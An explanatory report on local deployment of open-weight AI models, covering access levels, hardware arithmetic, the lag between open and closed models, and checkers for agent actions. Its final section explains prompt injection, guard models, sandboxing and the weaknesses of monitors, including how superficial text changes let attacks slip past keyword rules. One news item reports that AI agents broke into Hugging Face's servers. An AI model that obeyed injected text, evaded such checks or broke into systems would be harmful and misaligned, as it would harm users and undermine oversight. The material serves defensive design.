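# Running AI models locally from published weights: safety and governance trade-offs

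## Who holds the weights, the hardware and the controls

Local deployment means running an AI model on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls, such as a phone, a laptop or a company's own servers. With a provider service, the more familiar alternative, the model runs on the computers of its developer or a hosting company, and the user reaches it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Local deployment became practical for the public once developers began to publish the files that make up their models. It shifts power towards the user, who can keep prompts private and continue using the model whatever its developer later decides. The developer, and any regulator who relies on the developer, loses the means to notice misuse, repair a fault or withdraw the model.

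### Weights, tokens and inference

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Together with the model's code, they determine its outputs. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two language models that OpenAI published in August 2025, has 20.9 billion parameters. They fit in a file of just under 14 gigabytes. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens.

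Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. The software passes the text so far through the weights, obtains a score for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. This loop needs no connection to the developer. Anyone with the weights, the code and a large enough machine can run it and decide which other software runs before and after it.

Who runs a model affects safety because some safeguards are in the model and others are in the service around it. Training can make the model refuse certain requests, and those refusals remain when someone downloads the weights, though that user can train them away. Filters, account checks and usage logs belong to the service and are not part of the download. OpenAI warns in its model card that some developers will have to add safeguards to match the protections in its services. It used the title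 "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would be building the systems that use the model.

### Open-weight is not open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their essential components (weights, source code, training data, documentation) and with the freedom to use, study, modify and share them for any purpose, though it notes that experts still disagree about which components a release must include. Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition because their licence restricts use and Meta supplies the code for running them but not for training them. The gpt-oss models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but OpenAI describes their training data only as trillions of tokens with a focus on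 science, coding and general knowledge.

Journalists use "open-weight" and "open-source" loosely. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* treats Kimi, a Chinese model family, as capable of being both. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* says the newest member, Kimi K3, is not fully open source, because its developer, Moonshot AI, has withheld the complete training data and parts of the training process. Digital Trends is right under the stricter definition of open source. Laws use still other definitions.

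With the weights alone, a user can run the model, compress it, inspect its internal computations and fine-tune it (train it further on new data). According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search systems, the user cannot rebuild the model from a different mix of data, change the objective of its initial training or try another architecture. For control of a running model, though, the weights are what matter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, accordingly treats the release of weights alone as an open release.

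The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access to AI models, ranging from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. At the next three levels, users can reach a model only through one application (Midjourney v7), call it from other programs through an API (Claude 4), or fine-tune it on the developer's computers (GPT-5). Users receive the file containing the weights only at the levels beyond these.

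### Four arrangements

Publishing a model's weights determines who may run it, but not who actually does. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) names three places where inference on an open-weight model can happen: the user's own hardware, rented general-purpose cloud machines, and a dedicated host such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. By default, the model's developer doesn't see the requests in any of them. A dedicated host knows which model it is serving, so the developer can try to agree with the host on some monitoring. Renting cloud machines is more like local deployment because the customer chooses the software, although someone else owns the machines.

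The table compares two of these cases with a closed model on its developer's service and a remote model running inside attested hardware. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. The attested hardware in the table also shields that software's memory from the company that operates the machine.

| | Closed model, developer's service | Open-weight model, third-party host | Open-weight model, user's hardware | Remote model, attested hardware |
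|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read prompts** | Developer | Host; by default not the model's developer | User | The attested software; the operator only if that software passes prompts on |
| **Change the model** | Developer, at any time; user only where the developer sells fine-tuning | Host; user by taking the weights elsewhere | User | Operator, but a change in attested components shows up in the signed statement |
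| **Filter requests** | Developer | Host, and the user's own software | User; trained-in refusals last until someone removes them | Operator, through filters inside the attested software |
| **Keep logs** | Developer | Host | User | Operator, for traffic data such as time and volume; content only if the attested software records it |
| **End access** | Developer | Host, for its own service only | Nobody outside, while the machine works | Operator |

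The attested column describes how such a system should behave if the hardware is sound and someone competent has examined the software. It overlaps with the other columns because an operator can run either a closed or an open-weight model on attested hardware. This hardware can keep a user's data private from the provider, but the operator can still shut the system off. Only the user's own copy provides both privacy and independence from the provider.

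A closed model's filters can block legitimate work, and the customer cannot switch them off. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, wanted AI help to reconstruct an attack in which OpenAI agents had broken into its servers. CBS News reports that the guardrails of closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified the reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. The customer's lack of control over the filters is also what stops people from using closed models for illegitimate purposes.

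An organisation that hosts its own model gains control over it but also takes on the work of running it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's alert to companies, lists the organisation's responsibilities: access controls, maintenance, usage monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content, fixing vulnerabilities, and compliance with privacy and breach-notification rules. Because the organisation controls its own logs, a careless one may keep none. It may also lose the indemnity that many hosted services offer against legal claims over outputs. A managed host takes on part of this work, but it adds another company that handles the data.

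### Publishing a model and running one are separate decisions

Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Hosting sites can delist the file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but people who already have copies can upload them elsewhere or pass them from computer to computer. When a developer fixes a flaw in published weights, it can only post a corrected version and hope that people adopt it, whereas a provider can roll out a fix to every user of its service.

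Licences do little to restore the control developers lose when they publish weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

This permanence also benefits users, because nobody can take a downloaded model away from them. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which Kapoor and colleagues say makes scientific results harder to reproduce. A recall mechanism that could stop a criminal from using a model would also let the publisher cut off a laboratory in the middle of a study.

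Deployers, by contrast, decide where to run a model that already exists, and they can revisit that decision every month. A hospital can start with a host, move to its own servers and move back. But it cannot take back the prompts it has already sent to a host, which stay there for as long as the host keeps its logs.

A lawyer who wants help with confidential letters can download gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI says runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, disconnect her laptop from the network and have the model summarise the letters. The letters stay in her office. Her use adds no new published model and gives attackers nothing, since the weights have been public since August 2025. If she fine-tunes the model on her own letters, the altered weights stay on her laptop unless she separately decides to publish them.

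Her privacy alone therefore doesn't justify publishing the next, more capable model, whose dangers are also no reason to object to how she uses this one. Over time, though, the decision about publishing affects her, because her copy will age, and if developers stop releasing successors she can only keep improving the one she has. *Project Greenhouse* describes this as a dead end for organisations that depend on other people's releases. How much it limits her depends on the task. Summarising letters may never require a better model, but defending against new kinds of cyberattack probably will.

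It is just as common for people to use a published model without running it locally. Companies offer open-weight models as paid services, and many users never download the weights.

### Three questions for a verification tool

Whoever runs a model may want to check it, and "verification" can mean three different tasks. Suppose an assistant in a small firm drafts an email to a client, attaches an invoice and states a total of 41,200 euros.

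- **Is this action or output acceptable?** A guard model, a separate model that judges another model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions, might hold the email because the address is new or the attachment contains bank details.
- **Is this the model I was promised?** The firm tested one version and wants to know that no cheaper or tampered one has taken its place. On its own machine it can compare a digital fingerprint of the weights file with the one the publisher posted. For a remote model it never sees the file and needs other evidence, such as attestation.
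- **Is this claim correct?** Adding up the lines of the invoice settles the matter, and a spreadsheet can do it.

Answering one question tells the firm almost nothing about the others. The genuine model can get the sum wrong, and a correct sum can appear in an email that should never leave the firm. Whether an output is acceptable also depends on whose policy applies, as Hugging Face discovered. A provider's filter applies the provider's policy, while a filter on the user's machine applies the user's. The check can also run on a different machine from the model. For example, a guard model on a laptop can judge the actions that a closed model in a data centre proposes, before the laptop carries them out. People who don't want to run their main model themselves can therefore still use local checks.

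### From controlled access to Kimi K3

In 2019, OpenAI compromised between publishing and withholding GPT-2's weights by releasing smaller versions first and the full model later. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that independent researchers built a replica, OpenGPT2, from OpenAI's technical reports alone before the full release. Withholding weights is less effective when outsiders can afford to train their own model.

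OpenAI moved to API access with GPT-3 in 2020. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) generalized this practice, proposing that developers offer controlled, arm's-length interaction with their systems instead of disseminating them, so that dangerous capabilities are not widely accessible but safe ones remain available. Developers must then restrict how people use the system and prevent them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Developers who publish the weights almost entirely give up the second task, since modification is one of the main uses of weights.

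In early 2023, Meta offered the first Llama model to approved researchers, but the weights soon circulated far beyond them. Kapoor and colleagues cite the release as proof that limits on who may hold weights are hard to enforce. That autumn, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argued that a model that behaves safely under restricted access may not do so after release, because users can remove its safeguards and train in new capabilities without oversight. Kapoor and colleagues responded by asking for evidence of a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. They found that past studies of seven kinds of misuse mostly failed to measure this. Both points can be true, because lost safeguards make a model easier to misuse, but how much harm follows depends on what the misuser already had.

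By 2025 the strongest published models were no longer far behind the closed ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January, with results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. In August OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because OpenAI could not revoke the weights after release, it first fine-tuned the larger model for harmful work in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. It judged that even this version stayed below its threshold for "High" capability.

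Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 as a hosted service in July 2026 and published the weights within weeks, on July 27, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Under the licence, a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. K3 scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, though an independent British test found its cyber capabilities far behind those of the leading models.

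K3 was released during an American dispute over whether to restrict such models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a July letter opposing a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. K3 is still too large for most individuals to run on their own computers. Digital Trends estimates that its weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, about a hundred times the size of the file on the lawyer's laptop.

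## Memory, speed and cost of running a model yourself

The amount of fast memory in a computer and the speed at which data moves from that memory to the processor largely determine which open-weight models the computer can run. A user can estimate both requirements with simple arithmetic before downloading a model.

### Fitting the model into memory

Each weight takes up a certain number of bits, commonly 16 when a developer finishes training. Quantization lowers that number. The memory a model needs is then:

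*gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8, plus working memory*

The weights of a 35-billion-parameter model take up 70 gigabytes at 16 bits, 35 at 8 bits and 17.5 at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger because they also contain scaling factors for small groups of weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter in an August 2025 analysis. At that size, the same model would take up about 19 gigabytes.

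Most of the working memory goes to the context, meaning the text the model has read and written so far. The software stores intermediate numbers for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Epoch allowed 6.6 gibibytes (about 7.1 gigabytes) for the cache at a context of 8,000 tokens, and another 2 gibibytes for overhead. On these assumptions, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics processor (GPU) with 24 gigabytes of memory, can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 can hold one of about 40 billion.

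Long answers use up this space. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, and that its assumed cache grows to 15 gibibytes at that length. That would cut the RTX 5090's limit to roughly 25 billion parameters. Many recent models store far less per token than Epoch assumed, and models with very long contexts have to. Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At Epoch's rate, its cache alone would need about 800 gibibytes.

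### The speed ceiling

To write one token, the processor has to fetch from memory every weight that the token uses. When a machine serves a single user, fetching the weights usually takes much longer than calculating with them, so memory bandwidth sets a ceiling:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

This ceiling applies to generating text. The time it takes to read a long document depends more on the processor's calculating speed, because the software can process many tokens of a prompt at once. Using a remote model also adds network delay.

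In a dense model, every token uses every weight. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. All the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones, but the processor reads only those selected for the current token. The model therefore needs memory for its total parameters, while its speed depends mostly on its active parameters, the ones it uses per token. Epoch says mixture-of-experts models outperform dense models with the same number of active parameters but do worse than dense models with the same total.

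### A 35-billion-parameter model on three machines

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wanted an assistant that kept his data on his own machines. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he published the speeds he got from Qwen3.5:35B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI lists the hosted version as 35B-A3B, where "A3B" means that 3 billion parameters are active per token. At 4 bits per parameter, a machine has to hold 17.5 gigabytes of weights but reads only about 1.5 gigabytes for each token.

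The table compares his measurements with two ceilings, one for a dense model of the same size and one for the model's 3 billion active parameters. The bandwidths are the manufacturers' figures, and the ceilings are calculated at exactly 4 bits per weight.

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling if dense | Ceiling with 3 billion active | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with Nvidia 5090 GPU | 24 GB | 896 GB/s | 51 tokens/s | 597 tokens/s | 90 tokens/s |
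| Laptop with AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 15 tokens/s | 171 tokens/s | 51 tokens/s |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 16 tokens/s | 182 tokens/s | 60 tokens/s |

All three machines exceeded the maximum speed possible for a dense model of this size, by a factor of 1.8 on the Nvidia laptop and more than 3 on the other two.

They also fell far short of the ceiling for the active parameters. The Nvidia laptop reached 15% of it and the other machines about 30%. Reading 1.5 gigabytes should take the Nvidia laptop less than 2 milliseconds, but each token took 11 milliseconds. The rest of the time probably went on reading the cache, choosing experts and starting each token's many small calculations. The formula is therefore better at ruling machines out than at predicting their speed, especially for a model with few active parameters on fast memory.

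Buterin doesn't state how many bits per weight he used. On the Nvidia laptop it must have been close to 4, because at 6 bits the weights alone would take 26 gigabytes. Even then the fit was tight, and the popular program ollama could not fit the model onto the GPU, though llama-server could. The two machines with 128 gigabytes had room for an 8-bit version. If he used one there, their true speed ceilings were half those in the table, and the measured speeds came much closer to them.

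Buterin also tried a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. At 4 bits it needs 61 gigabytes, so it could not run on the Nvidia laptop, which has the fastest memory of the three machines. The AMD laptop managed 18 tokens a second and the DGX Spark 22. With about 10 billion active parameters, the ceilings would be 51 and 55. Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens a second too annoying to be worth it and considers 90 ideal, so both machines that could run the model were too slow by his standard.

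### What quantization costs in quality

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values, 16 at 4 bits and 256 at 8 bits. If a group of weights lies between −1 and 1 and the allowed values are evenly spaced, neighbouring values are less than 0.01 apart at 8 bits, 0.13 apart at 4 bits and 0.67 apart at 2 bits. Each rounding error is small, but the errors pass through every layer and can change which token gets the highest probability.

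The loss of accuracy from compression is usually hard to notice at 8 bits and modest at 4, and it grows quickly below that. It is most useful to compare models that take up the same memory, since 17.5 gigabytes can hold 35 billion parameters at 4 bits or half as many at 8. In 2023, Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments on models compressed to between 3 and 8 bits, and found that 4 bits almost always gave the best accuracy for a given amount of memory. For most people with a fixed amount of memory, the larger model at 4 bits is therefore the sensible starting point.

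That result may be somewhat optimistic for newer models. Models trained on more data per parameter tend to lose more performance when compressed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight language models has grown about threefold each year since 2022.

Some developers now avoid much of the problem by training the model with rounded weights so that it adapts to them. OpenAI did this for most of the weights in gpt-oss, which it released at just over 4 bits each, so there is no better 16-bit version. When somebody else has converted the model, however, the published benchmark scores and safety test results may come from a slightly better model than the one on the user's laptop, so the user has to repeat the tests that matter on the compressed copy.

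### At the frontier, local means a server

By the same memory rule, the strongest open-weight models are too large for any laptop. GLM-5, which Z.AI released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters. If its successor GLM-5.2 kept that size, its weights would need 372 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 744 at 8. Three of the 128-gigabyte machines could hold the 4-bit weights, with 12 gigabytes left for everything else. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs could hold them with 268 gigabytes left.

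Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at exactly 4 bits each. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the actual download size as about 1.56 terabytes, which is roughly 4.5 bits per parameter. Just holding the model in memory would take 13 machines with 128 gigabytes each. The makers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre GPUs, and several servers for production traffic. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more accelerators in its *State of Open Source AI* report and describes K3 as open, but says most of those who have it cannot run it.

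A hospital or bank that buys such a server still has local deployment in the full sense. An individual has to choose between running a much smaller model at home and running the large one on somebody else's computer. Some models fall in between, such as Inkling-Small from the American company Thinking Machines, which fits on a single data-centre GPU with at least 180 gigabytes of free memory.

### Why data centres are cheaper per token

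A machine that serves one person reads the active weights from memory for every token it generates, and its processor is idle for most of that time. A data centre batches requests from many users, so it can calculate the next token for all of them each time it reads the weights.

Suppose a server runs the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 256 users at once. Their tokens will need different experts, so in the worst case the server reads all 17.5 gigabytes of weights in each round. But each round produces 256 tokens, so the server reads about 0.07 gigabytes per token, about a twentieth of the 1.5 gigabytes that the single user's machine reads.

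The saving has limits. Each conversation has its own cache, which the server must store and read separately, so long contexts reduce the number of users whose requests it can process together. Larger batches also slow each user's response a little, and eventually calculation becomes the bottleneck. Still, a data centre can keep its machines busy around the clock, while a personal computer sits idle most of the day.

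Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that the price of output of roughly GPT-4's quality fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years. Epoch priced an RTX 5090 at just under $2,500 in 2025, which would buy 6.25 billion tokens at the lower price. Generating that many at 90 tokens a second would take more than two years of nonstop use, or over fifty years at an hour a day. This rough comparison leaves out electricity, the rest of the computer and the charge for reading prompts, and a desktop 5090 is faster than the laptop version. But correcting for these differences could not plausibly make a dedicated GPU pay for itself through light personal use. Someone who already owns the computer for other reasons pays only for the electricity.

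Sharing a machine can lower the cost per person. Buterin suggests that people who can't afford a high-end laptop buy one good machine with a group of friends and connect to it remotely, which also lets them batch their requests. A company with a large and steady workload has enough requests to batch on its own, and Business Standard says such companies can lower their long-term costs by running models internally. Others who run a model locally are mostly paying for privacy and control.

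The economics also help explain why open-weight models are so often used through hosted services. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026, measured in tokens, were open-weight, according to Mozilla's count.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most estimates measure the gap by how long ago the best closed model was as good as the best open-weight model is now. Epoch AI put this lag at four months in May 2026, up from three in October 2025. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, then averaged the lags.

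That test is lenient, because the open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resampled comparisons. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points. Epoch also finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap corresponds to about seven months of progress. Four months is therefore the low end of what Epoch's data support.

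Several other measurements also fall between three and five months. Mozilla calculated 4.4 months using data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 9 points higher. The newest figures are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days open-weight models take to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

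Other tests give longer lags. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier in its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Epoch found a lag of about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for cyber tasks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months for K3. He notes that its benchmark scores all come from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than rival models do in similar tests. Those extra tokens mean longer waits on slow local hardware.

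Epoch finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. This is a reason to take the longer estimates of the lag seriously. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, so the comparison leaves those out. Mozilla campaigns for open models and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so both have an interest in the result. Most of the evidence fits a lag of four months on well-known benchmarks and six to eight months on less familiar work.

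All these figures describe the best open-weight models, which need servers. Models that fit on a home computer are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared models small enough for a single gaming GPU with the best models of any size. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

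More recent data suggest a lag of about a year. Epoch scores the hosted version of Buterin's 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, from February 2026, at 144.9 on the ECI. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed model in March 2025, scored 144.6. The uncertainty is large because Qwen's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151, and a 4-bit copy may do slightly worse. In Mozilla's September 2026 report, the best open-weight model that fits on one server also trailed the top model, by 10 points, and the best that fits on one GPU trailed it by 23.

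Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 will be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. If he is right, home users will be able to run a model at GPT-5.4's level around the end of 2027 at the earliest, about 21 months after GPT-5.4's release. That would be a longer wait than Epoch measured in 2025.

### What a laptop model could and could not do

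Buterin's experience illustrates this lag. The 35-billion-parameter model wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake correctly at the first attempt, but failed to write a cryptographic function in Vyper, a niche language for Ethereum programs. He repeatedly asked it to fix its mistakes and tried coding by hand, then gave the problem to Claude, which solved it at once. He concludes that the model does very well on familiar tasks but quickly fails on unfamiliar ones. He also judges that the model and a laptop are not powerful enough for an agent that keeps improving a codebase unsupervised.

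It also made factual errors. In a task involving the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back, it used 312.5 kilometres instead of the correct 2,768. For research questions, he connected the model to a search engine and a local copy of Wikipedia, and required his approval before it could message anyone else. This simple setup produced better answers than a dedicated local research tool, though another language model judged the comparison.

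Transcription, summarising, translation and checking spelling and grammar worked well. He thinks much weaker laptops and even phones can handle these tasks, and his transcription software didn't need the GPU at all. Making pictures and video was slow. An image took about a minute on the Nvidia laptop, and five seconds of video took around 15 minutes. He still uses remote models for programming and other intellectual work, where he expects always to benefit from a more capable model.

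These are one user's trials from April 2026, without scores or repeated runs, and newer small models will do better on some of the tasks he found too hard. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Those models run on servers, so a user who wants that quality without depending on a provider has to buy or share much larger hardware.

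## Tools that check an AI's actions on the user's own machine

A user who needs a remote model for difficult work can still use their own machine to check what that model is about to do. This is most useful for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating apps, files and online services. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice does no harm until someone follows it, an agent can do harm directly, such as by making a wrong payment.

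### One payment, step by step

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a phone agent whose user asks it to send $30 to Daniel. At step 2, the agent finds Daniel's number, which ends in 0173, in WhatsApp. At step 6, in the payment app, it picks a recipient with a different number. It enters the amount at step 7 and taps "Send" at step 8, which opens a confirmation screen. Tapping "Confirm" at step 9 moves the money to the wrong person.

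A checker can prevent this if the agent only proposes each action and the software that carries it out waits for the checker's verdict. The checker reads the request (send $30 to Daniel), the state (the current screen and what has happened so far) and the proposed action (select this contact). It then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person. If it blocks the action, it can send the agent a reason, for example that the contact's number differs from the one in WhatsApp, and the agent can try again with the right contact.

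The checker needs all of this information because selecting a contact is harmless in itself, and the screen at step 6 doesn't show which number belongs to the Daniel the user meant. The checker can only catch the mistake by comparing the contact with the request and the earlier WhatsApp screen.

Agents go wrong by accident or because of prompt injection, which is text in an email, web page or advertisement that instructs the agent to do something its user never asked for. Training agents to ignore such text doesn't work reliably. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters obeyed injected instructions in roughly half of all attempts. At that rate, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has about a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once. Larger models may resist better, but a check outside the model doesn't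 depend on the model's resistance.

An outside check works only if the agent can't act without going through it. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* describes how Vitalik Buterin set this up for his messages. His agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can open only the files and connections he has listed. A separate program outside the sandbox controls his email and Signal accounts. The agent can use that program to read messages or send Buterin a note. If the agent tries to write to anyone else, the program opens a window and waits for him to confirm. He prefers this to relying on monitoring because harmful activity can finish before a monitor detects it.

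Some commercial guards check only the conversation. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. It checks what the user asks and what the agent finally answers, and in the paper's tests it was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 85.7% for a generic guard based on a language model. But it doesn't inspect the steps in between, which is where the payment to the wrong Daniel takes place.

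### What rules, guard models, proofs and people can catch

| Checker | How it decides | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules** | Compares amounts, addresses and permissions with set limits | Every transfer above a cap, every message after the user revokes access | Anything that depends on meaning, such as whether a letter is confidential |
| **Guard model** | Estimates, from its training, whether the action fits the request and the policy | Many violations for which nobody wrote a rule | Some violations of every kind, and more of the kinds its training left out |
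| **Proof checker** | Verifies each step of a formal proof | Any invalid step | A formal statement that doesn't express what the user wanted |
| **Human confirmation** | Compares the action with what the person wants | Conflicts with wishes the person never wrote down | Details that the window leaves out or a tired person doesn't read |

Fixed rules are the only checkers here that are both cheap and exact for individual actions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which policies such rules can enforce. One example is a daily limit per recipient, which allows a transfer only if

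*amount already sent today + proposed amount ≤ cap*

If a rule caps an agent's transfers at $100 over a set period and the agent has already sent $80, the rule blocks another $30, however convincing the email that prompted it. Enforcing the cap requires an accurate clock and record of past transfers, but no interpretation of the email.

Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy exactly only if every violation happens at a definite moment, so that the gate can block the action that would cause it. The policy "Every payment must eventually receive a confirmation" doesn't meet this condition. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow, and once the payment is made, the gate can no longer block it. The gate must also be able to store whatever the policy depends on, such as the running total for each recipient.

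Rules are also small enough to run on very limited hardware. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) proposes a layer of hard-coded logic, with no AI in it, that checks every action of an agent in a physical device. The layer would refuse a command that would overheat a boiler, whether it came from a local or a remote model. The paper reports no measurements of this design.

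Rules do much worse when the task requires understanding text. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested a rule-based checker that runs outside the language model. It significantly reduced unsafe behaviour in only two of the six models tested, for example from 10.2% to 3.6% in Gemma 4 31B. Attacks that triggered the rules ended in unsafe behaviour about as often as attacks that didn't. Superficial changes to the text cut the share of attacks flagged by the keyword rules from 38.7% to 0.4%. A later version that first cleaned up the text flagged 45.8%. Each result comes from a single run.

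Lists of permitted and forbidden requests have a similar problem. According to Pal and colleagues, a list of permitted requests rejects legitimate ones nobody thought to include, while a list of forbidden requests covers only those someone anticipated. Uber uses both kinds of list and writes them as descriptions for a model to interpret.

Guard models can handle cases that no list covers, but they also miss some actions they should flag. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its guard model did not flag an agent that submitted academic work under another person's identity. The guard mainly checked for injected instructions, data leaks and damage to systems, and this case involved none of them.

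### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

The number 829,348,951 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding them by trying the prime numbers in order takes a thousand attempts, the last of which is 7,919. Anyone given the answer, 7,919 × 104,729, can check it with one multiplication, no matter who found it or how.

Formal proofs are also usually easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a series of steps in a precise language, such as Lean, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If there are ten possible moves at each point and the shortest proof takes 30 moves, a blind search might have to try up to 10³⁰ sequences, while a checker only has to verify 30 steps. Real search programs are much more efficient than blind search, and real proofs can be far longer, but checking a proof usually still takes much less computation than finding one.

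Checking also requires less trust. A laptop can check a proof that took a data centre to find, even if the proof came from a remote model that often makes mistakes or from a company the user distrusts. The user has to trust only the laptop, the wording and assumptions of the claim, and the checking program, which can be small enough for experts to read in full.

Buterin hopes that AI will make it normal to write software in Lean and prove as many claims about it as possible. A remote model could write a payment program and prove that no series of requests can make the program send more than $100 a day to one recipient. The user's laptop would check the proof once, and the guarantee would cover every later payment.

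A user might want to know whether any series of actions could ever trigger a particular rule. Given such a series, the user can confirm that it triggers the rule by running the rule on it. But Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can determine in every case whether such a series exists. Simple caps and quotas avoid this problem because their counters only go up.

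A proof checker can't help with claims that nobody can state formally, such as "this email contains nothing confidential" or "this is the Daniel the user meant." A programmer could define "confidential" as containing a word from a list, and then prove that a program never sends such words. But a letter that describes a client's illness in other words would still go out. The difficult part is choosing the definition, which the proof checker has to take as given. For such a policy, Ray assumes that the gate must rely on a judge that sometimes makes mistakes.

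### MobileGrail, a guard model for phones

MobileGrail, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, is a guard model for agents that operate phone apps. Its main version has 2 billion parameters. According to its developers, earlier guards for such agents sent every screen to a large model in the cloud, including screens that showed payments, private messages and medical records.

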